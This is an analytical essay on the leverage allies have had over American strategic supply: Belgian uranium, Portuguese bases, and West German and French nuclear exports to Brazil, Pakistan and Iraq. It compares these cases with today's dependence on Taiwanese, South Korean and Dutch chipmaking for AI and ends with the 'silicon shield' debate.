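By the late 1950s Canada was letting its mines sell their surplus privately, and uranium was no longer scarce. Belgian authorities closed the Shinkolobwe uranium mine just before Congolese independence in 1960, according to The New Republic's *First They Mined for the Atomic Bomb. Now They're Mining for E.V.s*.

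### Bases in the Azores

Some allies held territory that American forces needed. Portugal owned the Azores, mid-Atlantic islands where aircraft could refuel and hunt submarines. The State Department's *The First Quebec Conference* shows that bases there were on the agenda for the 1943 meeting with Churchill. That autumn Washington promised to respect Portugal's rule over its colonies, and American forces later got their base.

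Portugal used the Azores as leverage again almost twenty years later. In 1961 the Kennedy administration voted against Portugal at the United Nations over its rule in Angola. American rights in the islands were due to expire at the end of 1962, and the Portuguese dictator, António Salazar, kept Washington unsure whether he would renew them. The Americans softened their position on Angola. Salazar then let them stay without signing a new long-term agreement, so he could raise the matter again whenever he liked. Belgium, by contrast, had signed away first refusal on its ore for more than a decade.

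### How much of the premise survives

Nuclear-era allies had some supply leverage over Washington, at least from 1942 to about 1953, but none in the later bargaining over non-proliferation. By the time Washington was pressing Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, it was usually the seller of uranium and enrichment. European enrichment plants began to weaken that position in the 1970s, but they did not make the United States dependent on its allies again.

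The Belgian case also suggests that a large share of supply does not by itself bring a large reward. Belgium had signed a long contract, relied on the buyers for its defence and could not have sold to the only other likely customer, the Soviet Union. Its bargaining power also faded in about a decade. Chipmaking allies could keep theirs longer if rival plants prove harder to build than mines.

The modest settlement of 1951 is a poor guide to how much Belgium could have obtained. Its negotiators said they would rather postpone an agreement than accept a bad one, but their June memorandum contained no threat to stop uranium deliveries. That year the Belgian Congo supplied three-quarters of America's uranium, and South African deliveries would not begin for another two years.

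## Why did West Germany and France export nuclear technology against American wishes?

In the 1970s, Brazil, Iran, Pakistan and Iraq all wanted to buy nuclear technology from West Germany and France. Washington wanted the two countries to turn down some of these sales, which gave them export leverage. Belgium had been in a weaker position because the United States and Britain were the only acceptable customers for its uranium.

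### Why enrichment and reprocessing are sensitive

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily. Most power reactors need fuel with around 3 per cent, and a uranium bomb usually needs around 90 per cent. An enrichment plant raises the share in many small steps, so the technology that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if the operator adds more steps. Reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium is another route to a bomb.

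A country that has reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plant must import its fuel and cannot easily turn it into a weapon. A country with a modern plant of either kind could generally build a bomb very soon after deciding to, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *A history of non-proliferation efforts*.

India's 1974 nuclear test showed that the danger was real, because India had relied on civilian help from Canada and the United States. American officials concluded that inspections were not enough and that suppliers should stop exporting the sensitive plants. European governments were more worried about the oil shock of 1973. They wanted nuclear power to replace imported oil, and their nuclear companies had only recently become competitive with American ones. *Roots of Animosity* (Hilfrich, 2014) quotes the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing,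 telling other leaders in May 1977 that the starting point "is energy needs, not the Non-Proliferation Treaty".

### The sale to Brazil

On 27 June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with eight power reactors over fifteen years, along with plants to enrich uranium, make fuel and reprocess it. No developing country had bought a full fuel cycle before. The agreement was worth about 12 billion marks, roughly $5 billion at the time, making it West Germany's largest export deal up to then. West Germany would also gain access to Brazilian uranium.

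Brazil had first approached the American company Westinghouse, but the American government did not let it export enrichment or reprocessing technology. *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* lists Brazil's motives as future energy needs, the hope of a nuclear industry and the appeal of being able to make explosives. The Brazilians also complained that American supplies of enriched uranium were uncertain.

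*From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) argues that West Germany's motives were mostly domestic. Helmut Schmidt, who became chancellor in 1974, needed to reduce unemployment, and his government expected the deal to create more than 100,000 jobs over fifteen years. The main contractor, Kraftwerk Union (KWU), was a joint venture of Siemens and AEG that wanted to break into a market dominated by General Electric and Westinghouse. It could not rely on domestic orders, which made up only 40 per cent of the industry's business.

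Bandarra draws on the historian William Gray's study of the German-American dispute. Gray adds that protests against a planned reactor at Wyhl made the government and industry more determined to export. Both expected less public opposition in countries like Spain and Iran. Gray also finds that the economics and research ministries supported generous technology transfers, while the Foreign Office wanted more restrictions.

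Brazil wanted gas centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. The technology belonged to Urenco, a consortium of Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, and the British and Dutch vetoed the export. West Germany instead offered its own jet nozzle process, which sends the gas round a tight curve so that the heavier molecules move outwards. This process was still experimental, and its developers needed a large customer to make it commercial. Peter Hermes, the Foreign Office official who led the negotiations, argued that it used so much electricity that Brazil would find it hard to misuse. But South Africa, which had also bought the technology, later used it to make nuclear explosives.

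Brazil had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so West Germany required it to accept IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement. Schmidt claimed that this bound Brazil more tightly than the treaty would have. American officials replied that inspectors would see only the plants the Germans had supplied, and that Brazil could use what it learned to build others. Hellmuth Roth, a disarmament specialist in the West German Foreign Office, made much the same objection before the signing. He called the idea that the sale served non-proliferation a "self-delusion". Foreign Minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher wrote on Roth's memorandum that they should hold consultations, but none took place.

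### The Ford administration asks for a delay

In March 1975 Fred Iklé, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked the West German government to wait until the main nuclear suppliers had agreed common rules. The State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy* summarises his meeting with the West German ambassador on 21 March. Iklé pointed out that the United States had more than fifty reactors but no reprocessing plant in operation, and he questioned why Brazil needed one. Hermes thought that American companies might take the contract if West Germany waited.

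Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll then asked for a delay until Bonn had added further safeguards. In response, Bonn negotiated the agreement with the IAEA, and officials later interviewed for a Wilson Center collection said the final safeguards went well beyond the original plans.

The most senior American officials hardly pressed West Germany over its nuclear sale to Brazil. President Ford did not raise it at a meeting in Washington in mid-June, and Henry Kissinger only suggested how to present it to the press. Kissinger feared that France would take over the contract if West Germany dropped it. In Congress, Senator John Pastore complained that the United States had put off withdrawing troops from Europe that year to satisfy the Germans, who then gave Brazil the means to make a bomb. Hilfrich records no threat from the administration linking troops to the sale.

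Kissinger became more worried in 1976, when Bonn was planning a similar deal with Iran. In May he asked Genscher to stop further sales of sensitive technology but said he would not act against the Brazilian contract. His adviser Helmut Sonnenfeldt had warned in March that coercing allies by cutting off their nuclear fuel "would mean the death knell for NATO". Kissinger preferred to avoid policies that would force Washington to choose between coercing allies and letting the policy fail if they refused to follow it.

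Kissinger was ready to compromise with Brazil too. According to *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency*, he wanted to let it master the fuel cycle in return for new non-proliferation commitments, and to give it American assistance. The Brazilians responded well, but he left office before completing a deal.

### Carter tries to stop the sale

Jimmy Carter had campaigned on stopping the Brazilian and Pakistani sales. In November 1976 his vice-president-elect, Walter Mondale, asked Schmidt to do nothing before the inauguration. Schmidt agreed to wait and admitted privately that politics might force him to give way.

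Schmidt became less flexible after Mondale visited Bonn in January 1977. Schmidt had asked for confidentiality, but newspapers soon reported that he had agreed to look for ways to change the treaty. The West German press and nuclear industry were already complaining about American interference.

Hermes went to Washington in February with no mandate to renegotiate. The Americans offered Brazil a guaranteed supply of enriched uranium, so it would not need its own plants. Hermes objected that recent American deliveries to Brazil and Europe had been late. He also said the offer would compete with Urenco, which had a contract to supply Brazil's first fuel. Warren Christopher, who led the American side, warned of "highly unwelcome consequences" if Bonn sent Brazil the blueprints without more consultation.

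In late March Carter asked West Germany to respond within 72 hours to a forthcoming statement on non-proliferation. Schmidt took this as an ultimatum. He told Secretary of State Cyrus Vance that he would lose face with parliament and industry if he abandoned the treaty, and he ordered officials to send the blueprints before Carter spoke on 7 April.

The United States did not carry out its warning. A week after his statement, Carter wrote to Schmidt proposing to suspend the argument until they could meet. An American official also told the European Commission that the United States would lift an embargo on uranium deliveries within six weeks.

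Pressuring Brazil was no more promising. The CIA judged that Brazil would almost certainly keep the sensitive technology despite American incentives, diplomatic pressure or minor economic sanctions. South Korea and Taiwan, which depended more on American protection, had yielded to American pressure over similar plants.

### Why Bonn kept the contract and gave up later sales

In June 1977 West Germany announced that it would stop exporting reprocessing plants and technology, but exempted existing contracts. It also quietly dropped its plans for nuclear cooperation with Iran.

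The signed contract was harder to abandon than future sales. West German companies had planned around it, and Schmidt had publicly promised to honour it. Abandoning it would have suggested to other customers that Washington could cancel West German exports. American pressure made withdrawal even harder because it turned a commercial agreement into a test of national independence. Genscher had told the Americans in March that Bonn could be more flexible if it seemed to be under less pressure.

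American pressure may not have been the main reason for the June decision either. Some historians give more credit to France, which had expected to stand with West Germany but changed its policy. Giscard warned Schmidt in May that France did not want to become his accomplice if the reprocessing technology sent to Brazil had originated in France. Britain had protested about the sale in 1975, and the Soviet Union was also uneasy.

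The Netherlands had more success than Carter in changing the terms because it could hold back fuel that the project needed, while Carter could only threaten consequences. In October 1976 Urenco agreed to supply enriched uranium for Brazil's reactors, but two months later the Dutch government demanded tougher guidelines. Any of Urenco's three partners could veto a delivery. After more than a year of argument, the partners agreed that Brazil would store its plutonium under West German supervision and IAEA safeguards, with access for Dutch and British officials on request. But the Dutch use of the veto also encouraged the Germans to find a way around it, and Schmidt concluded that West Germany should have its own enrichment plant.

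The Brazilian deal later shrank for other reasons. The CIA's *The Brazil-FRG Nuclear Accord* blames rising prices, uncertain technology and disputes over what counted as a transfer of technology. Only one of the eight planned reactors was finished, and it began operating in 2000. In 1978 Brazil started a nuclear programme outside the agreement. This gave some support to American suspicions about its intentions, though Hilfrich attributes the decision to the deal's failure to provide a full fuel cycle.

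### Why France stopped one sale and completed another

In 1976 France agreed to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan. Kissinger had already written to the French foreign minister to urge restraint and suggest that several countries in a region might share a plant, according to the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France*. In May Giscard defended the sale on American television, saying it had "all possible guarantees" against military use, Dawn reported.

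That December France announced that it would sell no more reprocessing plants. NZPA's *French nuclear decision* reported that this apparently did not affect the Pakistani contract. But two months later, French officials told the West Germans that France would give up that contract too if Carter could persuade Pakistan to agree. In October 1977 the French foreign ministry decided to stop the project.

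In 1978 France proposed changing the plant so that it would extract plutonium mixed with uranium, which is less useful for a bomb than pure plutonium. Pakistan refused, and France eventually stopped helping with the plant. The refusal made Pakistan's claim that the plant was for civilian use less believable, but the French ministry had already made its decision by then, so the refusal cannot have caused it.

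Hilfrich's account of French commercial interests helps explain why France could afford to stop selling reprocessing plants. France already had nuclear weapons, a full fuel cycle and a profitable domestic industry. American proposals would restrict new reprocessing plants but not existing French ones. French officials realised that France could earn more by reprocessing other countries' fuel than by selling them plants and turning them into competitors. West Germany depended more on exports and had no comparable business.

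France still wanted to avoid a public quarrel. In September 1978 the United States wanted a public announcement that the project was over, but French officials refused because they feared controversy at home, according to the State Department's *Next Steps on Pakistan Reprocessing Deal* (1978) and *Smith-Jacomet Meeting* (1978). At some point Christopher also urged a "low profile" to avoid embarrassing Giscard, DefenceTalk reported. French engineers were still working at the site in November and keeping their government informed, according to the State Department's *Pakistan Reprocessing Plant* (1978).

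Stopping the plant did not stop Pakistan's weapons programme. According to a State Department cable from September 1978, one of Giscard's staff told the American embassy that Pakistan was looking for another supplier. Pakistan was also developing centrifuges from designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen while working for a Dutch contractor to Urenco.

France was less cautious with Iraq. In 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq a large research reactor, Osirak, along with highly enriched fuel that Iraq might have been able to use in a bomb. Iraq was one of France's main oil suppliers and a promising market for its weapons and industrial exports. Iraq had also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so France could argue that the sale was legal and that the IAEA could inspect the reactor. France later proposed a less enriched fuel, but Iraq insisted on the original and received a first delivery in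 1980. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981, before it started operating.

### American control over fuel

Fuel gave the United States its strongest counter-leverage, meaning the ability to punish or override an ally's use of leverage. For years the American government was the only supplier of uranium enrichment outside the communist countries and could set prices freely, according to *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986). Its supply agreements limited what buyers could do with the material. In 1975 American officials opposed a French transfer of US-origin nuclear material to Brazil, according to documents in another Wilson Center collection.

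Congress extended this control in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The Act required American consent before a country could pass on any American nuclear material or equipment. It also required consent for reprocessing spent fuel if the fuel or the equipment that produced it came from the United States. A West German utility that wanted to reprocess American fuel in France might therefore need permission from Washington. The United States kept this right after the material left the country, much as today's foreign direct product rule extends American control to chips made abroad with American technology.

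The Act also applied these conditions to existing agreements, giving other governments two years to renegotiate or risk losing supplies, though it allowed exceptions. Schmidt called the law an "unfriendly act", but Carter applied it leniently, and he and later presidents used annual waivers to keep supplying fuel to the European Community. Congress had also ordered the government to cut off aid to countries that exported enrichment or reprocessing plants, but this hardly mattered to West Germany and France, which did not depend on American aid.

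### How Washington weakened its own control

In 1974 the American government stopped taking uranium enrichment orders from new customers because planners expected hundreds of new nuclear power stations and thought enrichment capacity would run out. European utilities were among those turned away, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Is trade action fair on U?*. A report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, listed maintaining American leverage among the policy issues raised by the shortage.

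New American plants were years away. A group led by the engineering company Bechtel was considering one that would cost almost $3 billion and open in the early to mid-1980s, according to the State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*. Private companies lost interest when the growth of nuclear power slowed.

In the 1950s Washington had discouraged plans for a joint European enrichment plant by offering Western Europe plenty of cheap uranium. It could not make that offer when it was refusing orders, and by then Europe had two enrichment projects of its own. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up Urenco under a treaty signed in 1970. France led the other, Eurodif, which became a company in 1973.

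The closure of the American order books came at a useful time for both projects, especially Eurodif, although it did not create either. Eurodif used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers and is economical only on a very large scale, so it needed partners who would both invest and promise to buy. Utilities that could no longer order from the United States had a good reason to sign up. In 1974 Eurodif decided to build a plant at Tricastin in southern France. France eventually held just over half the shares, and Italy, Belgium, Spain and Iran held the rest.

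The Soviet Union had also broken the American monopoly by agreeing to enrich uranium for France. The United States then offered to help Western Europe build a shared plant using American diffusion technology. The offer was valuable because the United States had kept the process secret for decades. The Europeans were sceptical, and the Americans abandoned it after disagreements within their own government.

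By 1978 the United States had eased its contract terms. It had previously required ten-year commitments that left most of the risk with the utilities, but an American official told the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, that the new contracts ran for a rolling five years and shared the risk. The United States kept consent rights over fuel it had already supplied, so its influence declined more slowly than its share of new orders.

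### What the exporters obtained from Washington

The United States could not control nuclear exports alone, because customers it turned away could go to Europe. In 1975 it began meeting in London with six other suppliers: Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. In 1976 the group grew to fifteen and agreed on export guidelines, which it published in 1978.

SIPRI places the United States and the Soviet Union on one side of the talks on export guidelines, and France, West Germany and Japan on the other. The Americans tried again to get the Brazilian and Pakistani contracts cancelled and failed. The guidelines were voluntary and did not require a buyer to put all its nuclear facilities under inspection, a condition that Congress later imposed on American exports. West Germany could therefore follow the guidelines and still supply Brazil.

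In April 1977 Carter said he was not trying to impose his will on countries such as France, West Germany, Britain and Japan, which wanted to reprocess fuel. He also proposed an international study of the fuel cycle, and forty-six countries took part between 1978 and 1980. The study gave the exporters and their customers a chance to challenge American policy but no new rights.

Japan benefited from West Germany's nuclear sale to Brazil. Michael Armacost, an Asia specialist on Carter's staff, argued that the United States could not fairly stop Japan from reprocessing after accepting that sale. Washington accepted the compromise over the Tokai reprocessing plant in September 1977.

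The exporters received little else. Carter's offer of guaranteed fuel was for Brazil and would not have replaced West Germany's lost orders. At a London summit in May 1977, he also rejected as impractical the idea that the United States might store other countries' spent fuel. His adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski realised afterwards that taking the fuel would be an important incentive for countries to give up reprocessing, but plans to do so were never carried out.

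Hilfrich does not describe Schmidt asking for compensation either. Schmidt wanted to complete the sale, and by early 1977 he had tied it so closely to national pride that accepting payment to cancel it would have been politically difficult. The Brazilian dispute therefore shows that a dependent ally could defy Washington over a valuable export, but not how much Washington would have paid to stop it.

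## How much would the loss of each ally's supply hurt?

American AI companies could not buy as many accelerators as they wanted in 2026, so they had little slack to absorb an interruption. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that chip manufacturing had overtaken electricity as the main limit on new computing capacity. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more production. CNAS concludes that scarcity gives the United States more leverage over where chips go. That is true for countries that want to buy accelerators, but scarcity weakens the US position with the countries that make them, because no idle factory elsewhere could replace the lost supply.

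### Taiwan's wafers and packaging

TSMC took 72.5 per cent of worldwide foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 per cent and the Chinese company SMIC 5.4 per cent. IDC (2026) forecast 44 per cent for TSMC in 2026, but it defines the industry more widely, including companies that make non-memory chips of their own design. Both figures include older chips and so understate how much AI depends on Taiwan. CNAS puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at roughly 90 per cent.

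The nearest substitutes for TSMC are Samsung and Intel. Both had 2-nanometre-generation chips on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But these were processors for phones and laptops, and Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share* (2026) notes that Samsung was still trying to improve its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. Nvidia would also have to redesign an accelerator for another company's process and order new masks.

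The larger problem is capacity. Samsung's foundry revenue is about a twelfth of TSMC's, and CNAS says a new plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Most of Samsung's advanced foundry lines are in South Korea, so replacing Taiwanese chips quickly would make the United States more dependent on another of the three allies.

Packaging ties production to Taiwan even when the wafer comes from elsewhere. TSMC already makes wafers for Nvidia in Arizona, but Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that they had to go to Taiwan to become finished processors. Nearly every major AI chip uses a TSMC packaging method called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), and TSMC's chief executive said in October that CoWoS was still customers' top choice, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex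 unchanged* (2026).

Packaging is probably easier to replace than fabrication. TSMC has greatly expanded its CoWoS packaging since 2023, when it was the main bottleneck. IDC gives a target of 125,000 wafers a month. But a CoWoS shortage reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 AI chip production from four million to three million.

### South Korea's memory, and Micron's

SK Hynix earned 50 per cent of the world's revenue from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. SK Hynix's share fell from 58 per cent the quarter before, but Samsung gained more than SK Hynix lost, so South Korea's combined share rose.

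Samsung and SK Hynix are also the largest producers of ordinary working memory (DRAM), which AI servers need. In the third quarter, Samsung had 38 per cent of the DRAM market, SK Hynix 29 per cent, Micron 21 per cent and China's CXMT 9 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

Micron is the obvious substitute for American buyers, but it would have to make five to six times as much HBM to cover the whole market. It could convert some of its ordinary memory lines, but a gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, so Micron would have to give up a lot of ordinary memory. Although Micron is an American company, it makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, so buyers would still depend partly on those countries.

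New memory plants will not help soon, because the main ones will start production only in 2028, according to the Counterpoint analysts quoted in ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026). Memory makers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, and they had learned from earlier booms to expand cautiously. The industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and now has three main ones.

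### Dutch machines and the engineers who service them

ASML is still the only maker of EUV machines. It sold 17 of its standard models in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It shipped 44 in 2025. ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at around 65 and planned to add 30 per cent for 2027, but by October it no longer expected that increase to meet its customers' demand.

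An EUV machine has no substitute, and there is no reliable estimate of how long a rival would need to build one. China is trying to, but American companies could hardly count on buying from China. Chipmakers can print some fine patterns with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and produces more defects. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon are alternative suppliers of DUV machines.

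The Netherlands has little direct leverage over the United States. Only 13 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter went to the United States, compared with 32 per cent to Taiwan and 31 per cent to South Korea. American AI companies depend mainly on ASML machines in other countries, so if the Dutch government blocked deliveries only to the United States, Taiwanese and South Korean plants could still supply those companies. The ban would mostly hurt efforts to make more chips in America, including Intel's plan to use ASML's newest type of EUV machine for its next process in 2028.

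The Dutch could also apply pressure by withholding servicing. ASML earned €3.3 billion from servicing and upgrading machines in the third quarter, 28 per cent of its revenue. Its accounts do not show how fast a machine's output would fall without this support. CNAS reports that TSMC has been putting off maintenance to get more wafers from its busiest lines. This suggests some work can wait, but if servicing stopped, a plant that had already postponed maintenance would have less time before its machines began to fail. It would also lose the upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers an hour.

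Japan also has chokepoints. Its companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats a wafer, and Tokyo Electron dominates the machines that apply and develop it. Photoresist deteriorates in storage, so chipmakers cannot stockpile several years' supply. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened licensing for exports of photoresist and two other chemicals to South Korea. South Korean plants kept running, partly because Japan continued to approve shipments. Seoul began funding domestic alternatives.

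### How soon would the harm begin?

A wafer typically spends three months or more in an advanced plant, and packaging and testing add several weeks. TSMC held 82 days of inventory in the third quarter of 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026). This figure compares the cost of TSMC's entire stock, including materials and unfinished wafers, with the cost of what it sells. It is a poor guide to how long American companies could last if Taiwan stopped exports, because most of that inventory would be stuck in TSMC's plants. Buyers would have only the chips that had already left the island, and they probably hold few spares during a shortage.

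Without South Korean HBM, TSMC could finish only as many accelerators as Micron's memory and existing stocks allowed. To make more, designers could put less memory on each accelerator and accept slower performance.

A halt to EUV deliveries would take much longer to reduce the supply of accelerators. Chipmakers have to install and test each machine before using it for production, and by October some were already asking about deliveries in 2029 and 2030. The table gives rough estimates of when each loss would begin to affect accelerator production.

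| Supply lost | Nearest substitute | Time to replace it | When accelerator production would suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's wafers | Samsung and Intel | Two to four years for new plants, plus redesign | Weeks to a few months |
| TSMC's packaging | Other packaging companies | Probably less than for wafers | Weeks |
| South Korean HBM | Micron | 2028 or later for most new plants | Weeks to a few months |
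| New EUV machines | None | Unknown | A year or more |
| Servicing of EUV machines | Chipmakers' own engineers, in part | Unknown | Probably months, and gradually |

Taiwan and South Korea could pressure a president within a single term. A Dutch ban on deliveries would take longer to have an effect, giving Washington time to retaliate or negotiate before it lost any chips.

### How much computing power would a halt cost?

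If the world's installed AI computing power grows by a factor of g each year, after T years it will be g^T times as large as today. If no new accelerators arrive during those T years and no old ones are retired, the total stays at today's level, which is g^(−T) of what it would have been. A one-year halt would therefore leave a third of the expected computing power if g = 3, or half if g = 2.

CNAS says that production of AI computing power is growing more than threefold a year. g measures growth in the total installed, but after several years of steady growth the two rates are nearly the same. If yearly production goes 1, 3, 9, 27, the total built goes 1, 4, 13, 40, growing by a factor of about 3.1 in the last year. At CNAS's rate, a one-year halt would leave about a third of the expected computing power, or slightly less.

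Other measures of growth give a wider range. At the low end, TSMC expects AI accelerators to grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year from 2024 to 2029. If this refers to revenue, it understates the growth in computing power, because newer chips do more work for the same money. At the high end, CNAS reports that the total bandwidth of HBM (how fast all that memory can move data) has grown more than fourfold a year. The table shows how much of the expected total would remain at each rate.

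| Yearly growth factor | Six-month halt | One-year halt | Two-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 (TSMC's forecast) | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 2 (illustration) | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 (CNAS, computing power produced) | 58% | 33% | 11% |
| 4 (CNAS, HBM bandwidth) | 50% | 25% | 6% |

A South Korean embargo would stop only part of accelerator production. If it removed a share s of new accelerators for T years, the fraction of the expected total left would be (1 − s) + s × g^(−T), where g is the total's expected annual growth factor. South Korea has about 82 per cent of HBM revenue, after correcting for rounding. With s = 0.82 and g = 3, a one-year embargo would leave 0.18 + 0.27, or about 45 per cent of the expected total. This assumes that each supplier's share of revenue matches the share of accelerators its memory could equip, and that Micron could not expand production within the year.

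If production resumed at its old level and growth rate after a total halt of T years, installed computing power would stay about T years behind its earlier path. It could catch up faster if the factories had kept running and stockpiled chips during the embargo.

The model leaves out several things. Old accelerators fail or become too expensive to run, which would make a halt more damaging. Chips already in transit and the few that other suppliers could provide would make it less damaging. Growth might have slowed anyway for lack of electricity or money. The model also leaves out better algorithms, so a one-year halt in accelerator supply would set AI progress back by less than a year.

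Existing data centres would keep working and running their models. Meta has already said it will keep some older data centres longer because it cannot get enough new servers. An AI company could also move accelerators from serving customers to training its next model. CNAS says a shortage forces companies to choose between tighter usage limits, higher prices, less research or smaller models. Anthropic had already tightened limits on its Claude models at busy times.

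An embargo would therefore slow American frontier AI but not eliminate it. Similarly, Belgium could have slowed the growth of the American nuclear arsenal in 1951 by withholding uranium, but the existing bombs would have remained. A year's delay would still alarm an American government that believed it was in a race with China, especially if Chinese factories continued to supply Chinese companies.

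### What would the seller lose?

TSMC depends heavily on its American customers. North America provided 74 per cent of its revenue in the last quarter of 2025, and China 9 per cent, according to TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. If North America's share was still 74 per cent, losing those customers would have cost TSMC about $35 billion that quarter. That would have left about $12 billion, less than the $13.8 billion it spent on plants and equipment. Other buyers could take some of the capacity, but American export rules would hinder sales to Chinese AI companies.

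South Korea might lose much less by withholding only HBM. Ordinary DRAM is so scarce that phone and computer makers have been struggling to get enough, and its revenue has been growing faster than HBM's. SK Hynix and Samsung could shift wafers from HBM to ordinary DRAM and find willing buyers. The shift would take time, and DRAM prices would fall as supply grew, but sellers rarely have such a good alternative during an embargo.

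A wider ban on memory would be far more expensive. Samsung earned $72.8 billion from DRAM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $55.3 billion, according to TrendForce figures in UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). TrendForce attributes that quarter's rise in contract prices mainly to extra orders from North American cloud companies. SK Hynix's long-term agreements with 14 major customers cover at least half its production capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026* (2026). An export ban could force the company to break some of these agreements, and customers might be slow to trust it again.

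Stopping Dutch machine sales to the United States would have cost ASML about €1.1 billion in the third quarter. To reduce the supply of accelerators substantially, the Dutch government would also have to stop sales to Taiwan and South Korea, which were worth another €5.3 billion, and so punish two countries with which it had no dispute. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026), but China could not replace these customers because export restrictions prevent it from buying EUV machines.

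### Estimates of the wider damage

According to Jacobs, a 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, forecast that US output would fall by 11 per cent if supplies of Taiwanese chips stopped. American output that year was about $26 trillion, so the loss would have been almost $3 trillion. TSMC's sales to North America are now about $140 billion a year. The loss would be so much larger than the sales because a missing chip can hold up a far more expensive product.

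The report is confidential, so outsiders cannot check how long a stoppage this estimate assumes or how quickly it expects companies to find other chips. The industry was seeking subsidies for American factories in 2022, so it had reason to emphasise the danger. The report's scenario covers chips for phones, cars and many other products as well as AI, so the loss from withholding only AI accelerators should be much smaller.

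The chip shortage during the COVID-19 pandemic gives some evidence from a real disruption. CNAS cites an estimate that it cost the car industry $210 billion in 2021, when manufacturers left cars worth tens of thousands of dollars unfinished because they lacked chips worth a few dollars. That is less than a tenth of the loss in the 2022 forecast, but it covers only one industry during a partial shortage. Chip factories were still operating, and carmakers were short largely because they had cancelled orders and lost their place to other buyers.

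The memory shortage of 2026 is another partial disruption. Analysts expected it to shrink the personal computer market by 11 per cent and the smartphone market by 13 per cent that year, although the factories were again still working. AI companies helped cause the shortage by outbidding consumer manufacturers for memory. An embargo aimed only at AI might return some of that memory to phones and computers, so consumers could benefit while AI companies suffered.

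The loss would then fall mainly on the companies building data centres. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, most of it for AI. Without accelerators, some of the buildings and power connections they had paid for would stand idle. These companies would have strong reasons to press the US government for a settlement, but they could also press it to punish the ally. Taiwan's economy is much smaller than that of the United States, so its own losses would hurt it more, and it would antagonise the country that sells it weapons.

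## Does Taiwan's chip industry protect Taiwan?

Taiwan might benefit from its chip industry even if it never withholds chips. According to the "silicon shield" argument, the island's importance in chipmaking deters a Chinese attack and commits other countries to its defence. Taiwan no longer has a defence treaty, so this protection, if real, would be worth more to it than most things it could request from Washington.

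### Addison's argument

The journalist Craig Addison set out the idea in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000), an opinion article for the International Herald Tribune. His book *Silicon Shield* followed in 2001. Taiwan was then the world's third-largest producer of computing hardware and the fourth-largest producer of semiconductors. American companies such as Dell and Cisco relied on it for parts and manufacturing.

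Addison argued that China would hesitate to attack because the damage would spread through the world's computer industry, and that the United States would step in to protect its own supply. In 2000 he called American action "highly probable". In 2001, after President George W. Bush had said that American forces would protect Taiwan, Addison previewed his book in the Taipei Times and called intervention "certain". Hsieh (2019) summarises the book as arguing that dependence on Taiwanese chips would compel other countries to act.

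He compared Taiwan to Kuwait, which he thought the United States had rescued from Iraq in 1991 mainly for its oil. But the oil had not deterred Iraq from invading, because Saddam Hussein did not expect anyone to interfere. Countries that depend on a place's exports may come to its rescue, but their dependence may not prevent an attack. An oilfield is also much easier to put back into production after a war than an advanced chip plant.

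Addison's other main example was Bill Clinton's decision to send two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan in 1996, after China test-fired missiles nearby. Addison interpreted the deployment partly as a warning not to disrupt the island's exports, but he gave no evidence that exports influenced Clinton. The United States had been protecting Taiwan since the 1950s, decades before TSMC was founded in 1987. China did not invade during those decades either, so the long peace is weak evidence that chips deter an invasion.

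### What would China lose?

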